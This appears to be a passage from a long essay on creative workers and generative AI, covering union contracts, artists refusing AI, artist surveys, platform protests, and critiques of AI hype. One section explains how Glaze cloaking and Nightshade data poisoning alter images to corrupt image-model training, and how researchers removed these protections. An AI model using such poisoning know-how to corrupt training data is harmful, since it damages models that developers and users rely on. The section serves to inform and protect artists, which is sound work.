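The two sides settled on a looser rule. Producers say they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", which the contract does not define. They must show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. The comparison with a replica matters because a replica can do much of what a synthetic can, but the performer it copies must consent and be paid. If the union thinks a producer has broken the rule, it can go to arbitration and seek more than the wage an actor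 would have earned in the role.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, long enough to disrupt a shooting schedule. He thinks the uncertainty itself will deter producers. That uncertainty could also work against the union, since an arbitrator might accept a generous definition of "value".

*Misaligned* would be an awkward test case even if a studio bound by the contract had made it, because the rule protects human roles that a human would otherwise play, and its lead is an AI being with no body or childhood. A producer could also avoid the rule by hiring a voice actor, since a character with a human voice doesn't meet the definition of a synthetic. The producer would have to give the voice actor union terms, but still wouldn't need a person on screen.

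### Enforcement so far

The writers' contract entitles the guild to regular meetings with each company about its use of AI. According to the guild's magazine, Written By, the guild had met every major studio by 2025 and had seen no evidence that any was using AI to write scripts or assigning writers to work on AI drafts. The rules may have removed the incentive to do either. But the guild depends largely on what studios disclose and what members notice, and neither would reveal an AI draft that never reached a writer.

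The guild's list of recent AI actions, updated in November 2026, includes court briefs, letters, consultation responses and support for legislation, but no grievances or arbitrations. There may have been some, since the list is about policy and unions often settle grievances privately. But there is little public evidence of how an arbitrator would interpret the new clauses.

In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the game *Fortnite*. The family of the late James Earl Jones, who had voiced the character, had agreed to its use. But the union complained that the company had replaced work that other performers could have done under the union's contract, without bargaining over the change.

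### Why freelancers can't bargain this way

Hollywood's unions negotiate with one body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, and a strike can shut down a set within hours. Illustrators and novelists sell to hundreds of publishers, agencies and businesses, few of which need any particular freelancer in a given week. If a hundred illustrators stopped taking commissions, their clients could hire others or use an image generator.

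American antitrust law is a further obstacle because it exempts employees' unions but generally treats freelancers as separate businesses. Illustrators who agreed on a minimum fee for book covers could therefore face a price-fixing case. In *Ring v. Spina* (1945), a federal appeals court doubted that the exemption covered the Dramatists Guild, since playwrights license their plays to producers instead of working for wages. Screenwriters gain the right to bargain as employees but give up the copyrights that playwrights and novelists usually keep.

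Other places give self-employed workers more freedom to bargain collectively. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines let those who work alone do so if their position resembles that of employees or if they face a much stronger buyer. Canada's Status of the Artist Act lets self-employed artists bargain with federal institutions and broadcasters. Neither measure gives an illustrator much leverage over a client who can easily go elsewhere.

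Many freelancers lobby governments instead, with slow results. At a meeting of British freelance journalists in Parliament in June 2026, their host, the MP John McDonnell, said, "We’re not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments" (The Freelance, *ʻNo means no’*, 2026). In a speech that September, Jack Thorne, president of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, compared writers' situation to enclosure, the fencing-off of England's common land (Woodley, *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure*, 2026).

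In the December essay *Don't Moan, Organise*, Jones (2026) criticises fellow writers and artists for constantly complaining about AI on Bluesky and Substack while staying away from direct action. The Hollywood contracts support the argument for organising, since workers who could halt production won enforceable rules that open letters have not. But freelance illustrators would find it difficult to copy the screenwriters' strike, and in the United States doing so might be illegal. They can still join unions, demonstrate and press for the right to bargain. Dutch authors and journalists did some of this when they took their demands to Meta's Amsterdam office.

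## The case for refusing generative AI

A freelance illustrator usually can't strike, but she can refuse to use generative AI or to work with people who do. Many creative workers refuse in protest against developers training AI on unlicensed work. Others would still refuse even if developers had paid for every work, because they object to what the software does to art and to the people who make it.

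### Objections that a licence would not meet

Keith Haring left *Unfinished Painting*, one of his last works, incomplete to represent how AIDS interrupts lives. In late 2023 someone posted a version completed with generative AI, and many people found it disrespectful to Haring and to others who had died of AIDS. Because the empty space was the subject of the painting, permission from the copyright owner would have done little to answer their objection.

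Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) recall the incident in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, a study based on interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States. Most of the artists cared about making things and giving them to people at least as much as about the finished object. One makes pottery to remind friends that they are loved. An embroiderer did not object to machine embroidery, because its makers don't pass it off as handwork. A fan artist told the researchers, "We need to value people around us more than we value products." If the value of a picture lies partly in the making, a generated picture can lack some of the value of a drawn one even when it looks as good.

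This argument applies to fewer cases than some refusers claim. A shop that needs a picture of a kettle probably doesn't care how the illustrator felt while drawing it, and an illustrator who loses the job mainly misses the fee. The argument also gives little reason to object to a stranger's private use of AI. Several of the artists accepted this, and minded AI far less when people used it for themselves and made no money from it.

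Refusers also worry that each use helps normalize AI. Once some artists work faster with it, employers may expect the same speed from everyone. One interviewee predicted that managers would cut a one-week deadline to two days because they had supplied a new tool. A model trained only on licensed work would create the same pressure. One illustrator's refusal does not noticeably affect an AI company's sales, but it may matter more in a small profession where art directors and artists know one another.

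The last argument is solidarity. An artist who could benefit from AI declines to use it because others are losing work to it, as a shopper might refuse to cross a picket line. The embroiderer felt guilty after once asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept, and called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values". But an illustrator who turns down AI work gives up the income without the union support that striking actors have.

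Licensing would still win over some of these artists, at least partly. One said that training with consent would be "a lot more ethical", though she would worry about models using her art to make images that demean other people. Another wanted artists to spend less time debating whether anyone should use AI and more on workers' rights.

### The appeal to the Luddites

Critics often call refusers Luddites, and some refusers have adopted the name. Taylor and colleagues compare their interviewees to the Luddites. They regard the Luddites as workers who saw that the future on offer was not meant for them, rather than as enemies of technology.

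The historical Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mainly between 1811 and 1816, in the name of a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. Their grievances varied by trade. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire worked on the knitting frame, a machine invented more than two hundred years earlier. They objected to employers who cut their rates, hired people without an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart and damaged the trade's reputation. They often spared the frames of employers who paid properly. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, opposed the shearing frame itself because it let less skilled workers do their job. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms.

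The sympathetic account therefore fits the knitters better than the croppers. The knitters' complaint about shoddy stockings is close to today's complaints about AI slop, and their dispute over rates resembles the Hollywood unions' disputes over rewrites and replicas. An illustrator who wants image generators gone is more like a cropper.

In his 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm called some machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". It could work because the machines stood in local workshops and belonged to employers the workers knew. An image model runs in distant data centres, and smashing one computer would achieve nothing. Some Luddite knitters won temporary pay rises, but Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January, and the shearing frame spread anyway.

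### A survey of 378 visual artists

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 people between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026). Anyone who identified as a professional visual artist or had earned any income from visual art could take part. About three quarters made their living mainly from their art. The researchers asked about use of generative AI, attitudes to it, experiences at work, effects on careers and personal background, mostly with multiple-choice scales and space for comments.

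| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Dislike generative AI | 99% |
| Strongly dislike it | 92% |
| Never use it in their work | 85% |
| Never use image generators in their work | 88% |
| Encounter AI-generated images in their work every day | 45% |
| Clients or employers expect faster work than before | 33% |
| Believe they compete with generative AI | 80% |
| Say it has reduced their income | 54% |

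If 99 percent dislike generative AI but only 85 percent never use it, roughly one artist in seven uses it despite disliking it. The comments suggest that many of those who had used it did so because an employer pressed them to or a client had used it first. One 3D artist who avoids image generators had received AI images from clients as a starting point. Software companies add to the pressure by building AI into ordinary tools. One graphic designer had stopped updating Photoshop to avoid its new AI features, and an illustrator had dropped Adobe's products entirely.

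About a third of respondents said their bosses or clients encouraged AI, about a third said they discouraged it, and the rest said they did neither. Those who were encouraged to use it tended to be employees. One recalled a boss saying that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", although departments had reported that it did some things much worse. Most of those whose clients discouraged AI were freelancers, and the clients worried about copyright, quality and reputation. One scientific illustrator said that art directors would blacklist anyone they caught using it. Freelancers seem to find it easier than employees to refuse AI, at least in fields such as publishing where clients want them to, even though they have less bargaining power in most disputes over it.

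The near-unanimous dislike is probably due in part to how the researchers recruited respondents. The first author, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited 35 through flyers at an artists' convention and through trusted colleagues. The other 343 came through invitations that spread from his network on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram. They had to show evidence such as a portfolio, and received no payment. Checking this evidence kept out impostors but did not balance opinions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a survey about AI's impact on the workplace may attract people with strong, negative views. Illustrators who quietly use AI, and fear that exposure would end their careers, have good reason to ignore the invitation.

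The 99 percent figure therefore can't be applied to the whole profession, especially since other surveys have found that AI use is common among creative workers. The survey is better evidence of what committed objectors do and what pressure they face.

### The interviews with queer artists

Taylor and colleagues recruited 15 artists through a web form posted on Reddit and Twitter, and interviewed each for about an hour between March and May 2024. They gave each artist a $25 gift card. In the recruitment notice they asked for attitudes "positive or negative", but the people who replied leaned negative, and the researchers then decided to focus on why they were sceptical. They don't claim that the group represents queer artists in general.

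These artists were less uniform than the survey's respondents. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight had never used it, six used it rarely and one used it sometimes. Only one earned a living mainly from art, so most were defending other people's jobs. Their accounts are therefore useful evidence of solidarity, though weak evidence of working conditions.

They refused AI in different ways. One now shows art only in person, which keeps it away from crawlers but also from most viewers. Another uses AI to edit pitch letters but would never use it to write her science fiction. A few liked the first image generators for their strange pictures, and lost interest as the software got better at imitating ordinary illustration. They object to using AI as a cheap substitute for an illustrator, but would welcome it as an odd medium of its own.

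The two studies are not fully independent. Jordan Taylor worked on both at Carnegie Mellon University, and both teams recruited partly through social media. The interviews also took place before image models became much better, when some of the artists were still trying to spot AI pictures by looking at the hands.

### Protests and departures from platforms

The first large protest took place on ArtStation, where game and film artists show their portfolios. In December 2022 users covered its trending page with an anti-AI logo by the illustrator Alexander Nanitchkov (PC Gamer, *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs*). Thousands took part and demanded that the site remove AI images (80 Level, *ArtStation Responds to the "No to AI-Generated Images" Protest*). ArtStation declined, but offered a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to forbid AI training. It explained in *NoAI Tagging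 on Projects* (2022) that AI's place in copyright law was "new and unsettled".

The protesters wanted different things. In *For solidarity*, the artist samirai wrote that "AI is cool" but objected to how developers train it. In *Special New Artwork You Don’t Want To Miss*, another artist, happyrock, thought AI images did not belong on a professional portfolio site.

Almost four years later, ArtStation gave the first group most of what it wanted. In September 2026, weeks after the design-software company KitBash bought the site from Epic Games, ArtStation switched on the NoAI tag for all new and existing work. It also began working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers, though it admitted that no measure could make scraping impossible. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* adds that ArtStation still accepts AI images, though the site concedes that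 its labels and filters have not stopped them from crowding out other work. *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) notes that some artists thought there was an easier solution.

Other organisers have been stricter. Comic-Con banned AI work from its art show after artists complained, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. Some artists have moved to Cara, a portfolio app launched in January 2023 that prohibits AI art and tries to deter scraping, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta To Use Public Photos and Posts To Train AI*.

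Leaving Instagram is harder, because many artists find their customers there. In July 2026 its owner, Meta, let people generate images by tagging public Instagram accounts, then withdrew the option within days after a backlash reported in Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026). That autumn Meta proposed new terms of service that artists feared would let it train AI freely on their work. Megan Wimberley, the founder of Cowgirl Artists of America, called for a "Meta blackout", in which artists would stop posting for a week from 30 October. Meta delayed the new terms from 30 October to 20 November, then on 5 November postponed them indefinitely, leaving the existing terms in force. It said it wanted to continue talking to those affected, according to InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram* (2026), a Ukrainian account of CNN's reporting.

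Some artists left anyway. Samantha Waldron, who co-founded a photography studio in Wisconsin, deleted its Facebook pages and most of its Instagram posts, and said she felt relieved. The New York painter Andrew Scott objected instead to someone using his work to generate videos, one of which had 50 million views. When Scott confronted the imitator, they admitted it, then unfollowed him and carried on. Both cases appear in 凤凰网's *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (2026), a Chinese report on the same departures.

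Nobody has published a count of how many artists have left Instagram and Facebook. CNN spoke to "over a dozen" artists, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Artists quitting Instagram, Facebook over AI fears* (2026), which is enough to show why people leave. Leaving may also protect artists less than they hope. The proposed terms would also have covered data from outside websites, according to 凤凰网, and an imitator like Scott's needs only a copy of the pictures. Moving to Patreon, one of the alternatives artists mentioned, might help a little, since 404 Media reported that Patreon blocks known AI training crawlers across its network.

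### Pressure on publishers, software makers and other artists

People who refuse to use generative AI have also pressed companies to do the same. In June 2025 more than 70 authors, including Lauren Groff and Dennis Lehane, asked American publishers to promise that "they will never release books that were created by machines." They also asked publishers to keep human staff and hire only human audiobook narrators. Their petition gained more than 1,100 signatures in a day, according to Michigan Public's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI*.

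One of the organisers, the novelist Rioghnach Robinson, said publishers might be the last line of defence, because two federal judges had just ruled for AI companies in copyright cases. She feared that publishers would generate books to compete with their own authors. The authors' more detailed request covered AI tools built on copyrighted work without consent or payment, so a publisher using a licensed tool could have met it and still broken the broader promise. Of the five large publishers that NPR contacted, only Simon & Schuster replied in time. It promised to protect authors' intellectual property but did not mention machine-made books.

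The Union of Musicians and Allied Workers (UMAW) similarly demands that streaming services reject AI-generated tracks outright, and it wants the whole industry to label such music. Bandcamp, which sells music directly from artists to fans, came close to meeting the first demand in January 2026, when it banned anything made "wholly or in substantial part by AI", according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). Spotify chose labels instead, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Labels may help listeners avoid AI-generated music, but they don't stop it from reducing musicians' royalties.

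The maker of Procreate, an iPad drawing app used by designers and illustrators, has gone further than any other software company in rejecting generative AI. In August 2024 its chief executive, James Cuda, promised users that the company would not put the technology into its products. The company said generative AI was "built on a foundation of theft" and was "ripping the humanity out of things". The second objection would still apply if AI companies licensed their training data. The pledge was also good marketing to customers annoyed by the AI features in Adobe's software, though that doesn't make it insincere.

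Pressure on fellow artists can be harsher. On 6 August 2026 the author Lily Lachance, a self-described "anti-gen-AI absolutist", drew attention on Bluesky to 13 writers who had taken part in a Google study in 2022. Each had spent eight weeks writing a story with access to Wordcraft, a text editor connected to a Google language model. They could use as much or as little of its output as they liked, and at least one used none. Lachance vowed never to read the writers again, and others circulated their names and threatened boycotts, according to Engadget's *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study*.

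Eugenia Triantafyllou, one of the 13, replied that she had not known the model was trained on copyrighted work and had since come to hate such systems. Another, Talabi, wrote, "I saw how the sausage was made and rejected it." Critics pointed out that several participants had told Google at the time that they worried about where the suggestions came from. The novelist Vajra Chandrasekera called participation a mistake, but not one to hold against writers who no longer supported AI.

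His standard seems fairer, because the study began before ChatGPT existed and before most authors had an opinion on language models. Public shaming makes refusal more than a private preference, but it falls on individual writers whom readers can easily punish, while Google loses nothing. It also gives the next writer who tries AI a reason to hide it.

### How cloaking works

Cloaking means changing an image or text in ways people barely notice so that models learn the wrong thing from it, or nothing. It appeals to artists who can't block crawlers themselves. Most lack access to the tools or don't know how to use them, according to UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers*. A cloak also stays with the picture when someone reposts it, unlike a robots.txt file.

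The best-known tool is Glaze, which a team at the University of Chicago released in 2023 to stop people from training models to imitate a particular artist. It exploits a difference between human sight and computer vision. A model converts a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, that represent its content and style. Small changes to many pixels can shift those numbers a great deal while the picture looks almost the same to a person. Glaze uses this in four steps:

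1. The program chooses a style quite unlike the artist's own, such as thick oil painting for an illustrator who uses thin ink outlines.
2. It makes a temporary copy of the artist's picture, x, redrawn in that style. Call the copy S(x).
3. It computes the features of both pictures, F(x) and F(S(x)).
4. It searches for a small change, d, that brings the features of the altered original close to those of the redrawn copy, then saves x + d for the artist to post.

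In mathematical terms, the program looks for the d that makes

‖F(x + d) − F(S(x))‖² as small as possible, while P(x, x + d) ≤ p.

The first expression is the squared distance between the two sets of features. P estimates how different the original and altered pictures look to a person, and p is the largest difference the artist will accept. A higher p gives stronger protection but leaves more visible marks.

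Suppose a model used only two features, one for ink outlines and one for thick paint (the numbers here are invented). The original scores 0.9 and 0.1, and the redrawn copy scores 0.1 and 0.9, so the squared distance between them is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. After the search, the cloaked picture might score 0.25 and 0.75, which reduces its squared distance from the copy to 0.045. A person still sees ink outlines, but a model that trains on enough such pictures links the illustrator's name to thick paint.

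Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) tested Glaze, their cloaking tool, with the help of more than a thousand artists. They trained models on cloaked pictures and judged the imitations by artists' ratings and an automatic measure of style. They reported success rates above 92 percent in normal conditions and above 85 percent against the countermeasures they tried. Established artists get less protection, because imitators can train on uncloaked pictures those artists have already posted.

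Nightshade, which the same laboratory released in January 2024, is meant to damage image models. It applies a similar method to subjects instead of styles. It alters a picture of a dog so that its features resemble a cat's, while the caption remains "dog". A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts drawing cats when users ask for dogs.

A model may learn from billions of pictures, but only thousands may show any one subject, so a small number of poisoned ones can affect what it draws. In *Nightshade* (2024), Shan, Ding and colleagues used fewer than 100 poisoned pictures to change what a version of Stable Diffusion drew for a chosen word. The damage spread to related words, and attacks on many words at once could spoil the model's output generally. But the researchers controlled the training in these experiments, and there is little public evidence that Nightshade has harmed a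 commercial model.

Glaze protects the artist who uses it, while Nightshade has almost no effect unless many people use it. Nightshade's creators say they want to make unlicensed training expensive enough that developers would rather pay for a licence. That would suit campaigners for consent and payment, but not people who reject generative AI altogether, because it would make the AI industry healthier.

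### Removing a cloak

Other researchers soon found weaknesses. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools against an imitator who processes the pictures before training. Simple, widely available methods removed much of the protection, and human judges often found the resulting imitations about as good as those made from unprotected art. In 2025 Foerster and colleagues presented *LightShed*, which detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98 percent accuracy and could largely remove them. It also worked to some extent on other tools, including Glaze.

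Artists who use Glaze are at a structural disadvantage because they can't update copies of their work that other people have already downloaded. The Chicago team can improve Glaze, but anyone who saves a cloaked picture today can wait for a better way to remove the cloak.

If a developer detects a protected picture and leaves it out of the training data, the artist has got what she wanted. She loses only if the developer removes the protection and trains on the picture anyway. A cloak may therefore still deter careless scraping, or a casual imitator who doesn't know how to remove it, but it offers little protection against someone determined to copy a particular artist.

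Text is harder to cloak, because changing a word changes what people read. Fonts such as Sans AI raise the question of whether a typeface could help. Crawlers usually collect the character codes behind a page and ignore the shapes of the letters, so an unusual typeface alone protects only text inside images. A font can do more if the page stores the wrong characters and the font draws the right ones in their place. Readers then see a normal sentence, while crawlers and the screen readers that blind people use get gibberish. Search engines also can no longer find the page by its words. A developer could still photograph the page and extract the text with ordinary text-recognition software.

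## The case that AI's promises are hype

Critics of AI hype argue that claims about what AI can do, or the good it will bring, go well beyond the evidence, and that employers who believe these claims will replace good work with bad. Their concern differs from that of illustrators who cloak their pictures because image models work well enough to threaten them.

The most prominent of these critics are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team. They started a podcast in 2022 to make fun of inflated claims. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that companies use the term "AI" to make software seem intelligent, excuse present harm with promises of future benefits, and profit even from talk of danger.

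### What the term "AI" covers

Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term because it doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. "It sells the tech as more than it is," Bender said in an interview published by GeekWire. Bender and Hanna prefer "automation", which makes people ask what a system automates. The task might be deciding who gets bail, matching faces, recommending films, transcribing speech or generating pictures. A single label for all of these lets a company use the success of one product to sell another.

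The mathematician John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer workshop. According to Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he needed a name that would tie together unrelated problems and appeal to funders. Researchers then promised too much, and American and British funders cut their support after disappointing reports in 1966 and 1973.

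Chatbots make the label especially persuasive. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. If someone typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so he wouldn't see her conversation with it. Bender argues that people understand language by working out what its author meant, so fluent text makes them imagine an author even when there isn't one.

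In 2021 Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that the models string together likely words without knowing what they mean. Cory Doctorow called AI "just a word guessing program" in a speech he published in December 2025 (quoted in Kagan-Kans, 2026, *The left is missing out on AI*).

Bender and Hanna accept some of the tools that companies sell as AI, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest attention. Their examples of harm include false arrests after face-recognition errors, a formula that assigned British exam grades in 2020, and a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. These systems have little in common technically, so the book's criticism of the word "AI" partly applies to the book itself. But in each case people trusted a machine's output more than they should have.

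### The promises and who made them

Most of the famous promises come from people who run AI companies or supply them.

| Promise | Who made it |
|---|---|
| A cure for cancer | Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in 2025 that "maybe" AI could find one with 10 gigawatts of computing power |
| An end to disease | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that it might be possible within about a decade |
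| Fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five to ten | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in 2024 |
| A solution to climate change | Altman in 2024, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 |
| Abundance, with a "universal high income" and no need to work | Elon Musk, in 2023 |
| A four-day week | Kamelia Aryafar of Google Cloud, who wrote in 2022 that AI could help to bring it about |

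Some of these promises are hedged, and several are about a future too distant to check. That makes them useful to a company that needs money, land and electricity now. Altman made his remark about cancer in a post where he argued for far more computing infrastructure.

The promise that AI will help the climate shows most clearly the problem with using one word for different technologies. Huang said in an interview that "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel" within four or five years, but advised anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) reply in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that he was talking about two different technologies. The programs that help with climate modelling, new materials and wildlife monitoring are mostly small and don't generate text or images. The new data centres are mainly for large language models, which have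 done little for the climate so far.

Critics can exaggerate too. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that AI agents would need 200 gigawatts to handle Google's 13.7 billion daily searches, almost half the average load on the American grid. That is about 350 watt-hours per search, enough to run a microwave oven for 20 minutes. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours. An agent does far more work than answering a single prompt requires, but the 200-gigawatt figure implies that it uses more than a thousand times as much energy.

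### What AI can now do

Much of the earlier scepticism about AI's abilities is out of date. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. An internal OpenAI system proved that it can, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The announcement caused controversy, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted, but the proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

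A chatbot like ELIZA can charm a lonely user with fluent text, but that can't explain this result, because a proof checker rejects a false step however well the model words it. Bender may still be right that language models understand nothing, depending on what understanding is. But employers and illustrators can no longer use her view to predict what the software will be unable to do.

Eye magazine points out that Bender and Hanna finished their book in late 2024, before most of this progress. Kagan-Kans argues that the autocomplete view was perhaps defensible in 2023 but has since become a reason for the political left to ignore AI. Bender and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, both published updates on the parrot comparison in 2026. Salvaggio (2026) calls the comparison "an increasingly contested analogy" in *🎯🦜*.

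A proof may still do little for people outside mathematics. Kovac reports in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that any practical uses may be years away, if they ever come.

Some leading mathematicians doubt that such results help mathematics much. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the field's highest honours, published a declaration that gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, quotes their complaint that companies announce solutions "in a rush", with no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. Pachter agrees, but thinks mathematicians have also neglected their own students and ideas. Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in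 Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed.

The medallists' objection resembles that of artists who refuse AI because they value making pictures. Neither objection depends on the software doing bad work.

### Productivity and pay

Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they write that nobody has yet quantified how much time AI saves employees. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that those with an AI assistant solved about 15 percent more problems an hour, with novices gaining the most.

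Luccioni and LaCroix rely instead on a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. The result is a good reason to be wary of people's own estimates, but it is now out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

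Faster work doesn't automatically bring higher pay or shorter hours. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) examined 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including journalism. Chatbots saved their users about 3 percent of their working time and had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. That saving is about 72 minutes in a 40-hour week, while a four-day week would require saving eight hours. The data end in 2024, so they don't cover the effects of stronger models since then. But even a much larger saving would go to employers unless workers could bargain for a share, as the Hollywood unions have tried to do.

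Employers have already used AI's promised productivity to justify job cuts. Luccioni and LaCroix report that American companies cited AI for more than 100,000 job losses in 2026. The figure is based on the reasons employers gave, and an employer may prefer blaming AI to blaming weak sales. It is therefore poor evidence that AI was doing the work, but it supports the critics' claim that hype can lead to layoffs whether or not the software can replace the workers.

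Their evidence that such cuts don't pay is weaker. They cite a study in which share prices fell over the following months at 56 percent of companies that announced staff cuts. That is only slightly more than half, and it means little without knowing how similar companies did. Share prices also reflect what investors expect to gain, which may have little to do with what the public gains.

### Medicine

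The best evidence that AI benefits medicine comes from the kind of tool that Bender and Hanna accept. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read breast scans found 29 percent more cancers than the usual two-reader system, with 44 percent less reading work. Results published in January 2026 showed that the rate of cancers found between screenings was no worse. The trial's software looks for signs of cancer in images, so its success is almost no evidence about whether a language model will cure any disease.

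Generative AI has helped to design drugs, but there is much less evidence that those drugs help patients. Insilico Medicine used it to develop rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Only 71 people took part, so the result justified little more than a larger trial.

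The critics are therefore right that AI's grandest promises, such as ending disease or making paid work optional, are far from fulfilled. But they are wrong if they mean that AI has brought no benefits, because it has produced specific gains, such as helping radiologists read scans faster and new support workers solve more problems.

### Why protest against "AI" may help the companies

Luccioni, a researcher on AI's environmental impact, and LaCroix, a philosopher, apply the critique of hype to the opponents of AI. They identify three ways in which the term is indeterminate:

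- **Reference:** People use the word for different things and often switch between them without noticing. At protests against AI, some posters show killer robots and others give figures for the water that chatbots use.
- **Concept:** Nobody agrees on what a system must do to count as AI. South Korean law stresses the imitation of human thought, while the European Union's emphasises autonomy.
- **Ontology:** There may be no single natural kind of technology behind the word, even if everyone agreed on a definition. "Weed" is a similar case outside computing, since gardeners know what they mean by it but weeds are not a botanical family.

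None of these logically implies the others. For example, a parliament could settle the definition of AI by law, but the systems it covered might still have no common nature.

Luccioni and LaCroix then turn to the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who described "moral panic" in a 1972 book about Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups. In his account, the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn a group as a threat to society, and experts propose remedies. The authorities then bring in controls that often outlast the panic. The condemned group becomes a "folk devil", which distracts people from the real causes of their worries.

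Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the panic over AI follows Cohen's model of moral panic, with two changes. The people raising the alarm include the heads of the companies that make the product, whereas in Cohen's model they stand outside the group they condemn. The folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful machine instead of a marginalised group of people. Luccioni and LaCroix conclude that protest against "AI" as one thing can strengthen the hype, because it treats many separate products as a single powerful agent. Such protest also makes it easier for a company to blame "AI" for its managers' decisions.

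The argument about responsibility is persuasive, because "AI took my job" leaves out the art director who cancelled the commission. But Luccioni and LaCroix offer no direct evidence that protests make investors or the public believe more of the hype. They themselves report that opposition has halted data-centre construction in several places, which hurts a company regardless of the protesters' slogans.

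"Moral panic" is also an awkward term for anxieties they call "genuine and justified". They define a panic as involving outrage far beyond the actual harm, yet they document pollution, insecure work and false accusations against writers. They don't apply the term to copyright lawsuits and strikes, which they regard as direct responses to real harms.

Most of the creative workers' formal demands avoid the mistake of treating AI as a single thing. The Statement on AI Training objects to one practice, the unlicensed use of creative works, and SAG-AFTRA's contracts distinguish a digital replica from a synthetic performer. The anti-AI logo that covered ArtStation in 2022 is closer to what Luccioni and LaCroix criticize, but its broad message brought together people who would never agree on a detailed demand, as broad slogans can.

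They also cite the survey in which 99 percent of visual artists disliked generative AI as evidence of "a massive rejection" by the artistic community, but the survey's sample was self-selected and can't support a claim that broad.

### Are warnings of catastrophe marketing?

In late 2023 the American senator Chuck Schumer asked a room of researchers, executives and campaigners for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna consider such numbers a "ruse" that makes AI companies seem godlike and distracts from people whom automated systems are already hurting. In an interview with KQED they described AI's boosters and doomers as two sides of the same coin. Luccioni and LaCroix add that a company claiming its product could end civilisation is also claiming that the product is immensely powerful and therefore valuable.

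This plausibly explains why a company might welcome such warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false or insincere. A drug company might profit from warning about an epidemic that really is coming. Luccioni and LaCroix also acknowledge that some of the field's most respected researchers have given warnings, and that thousands of people have signed letters calling for a halt or pause in AI development. Two of the people in Schumer's room, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, are university scientists who have long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A pause would cost AI companies money, so people trying to help those companies would be unlikely to call for one.

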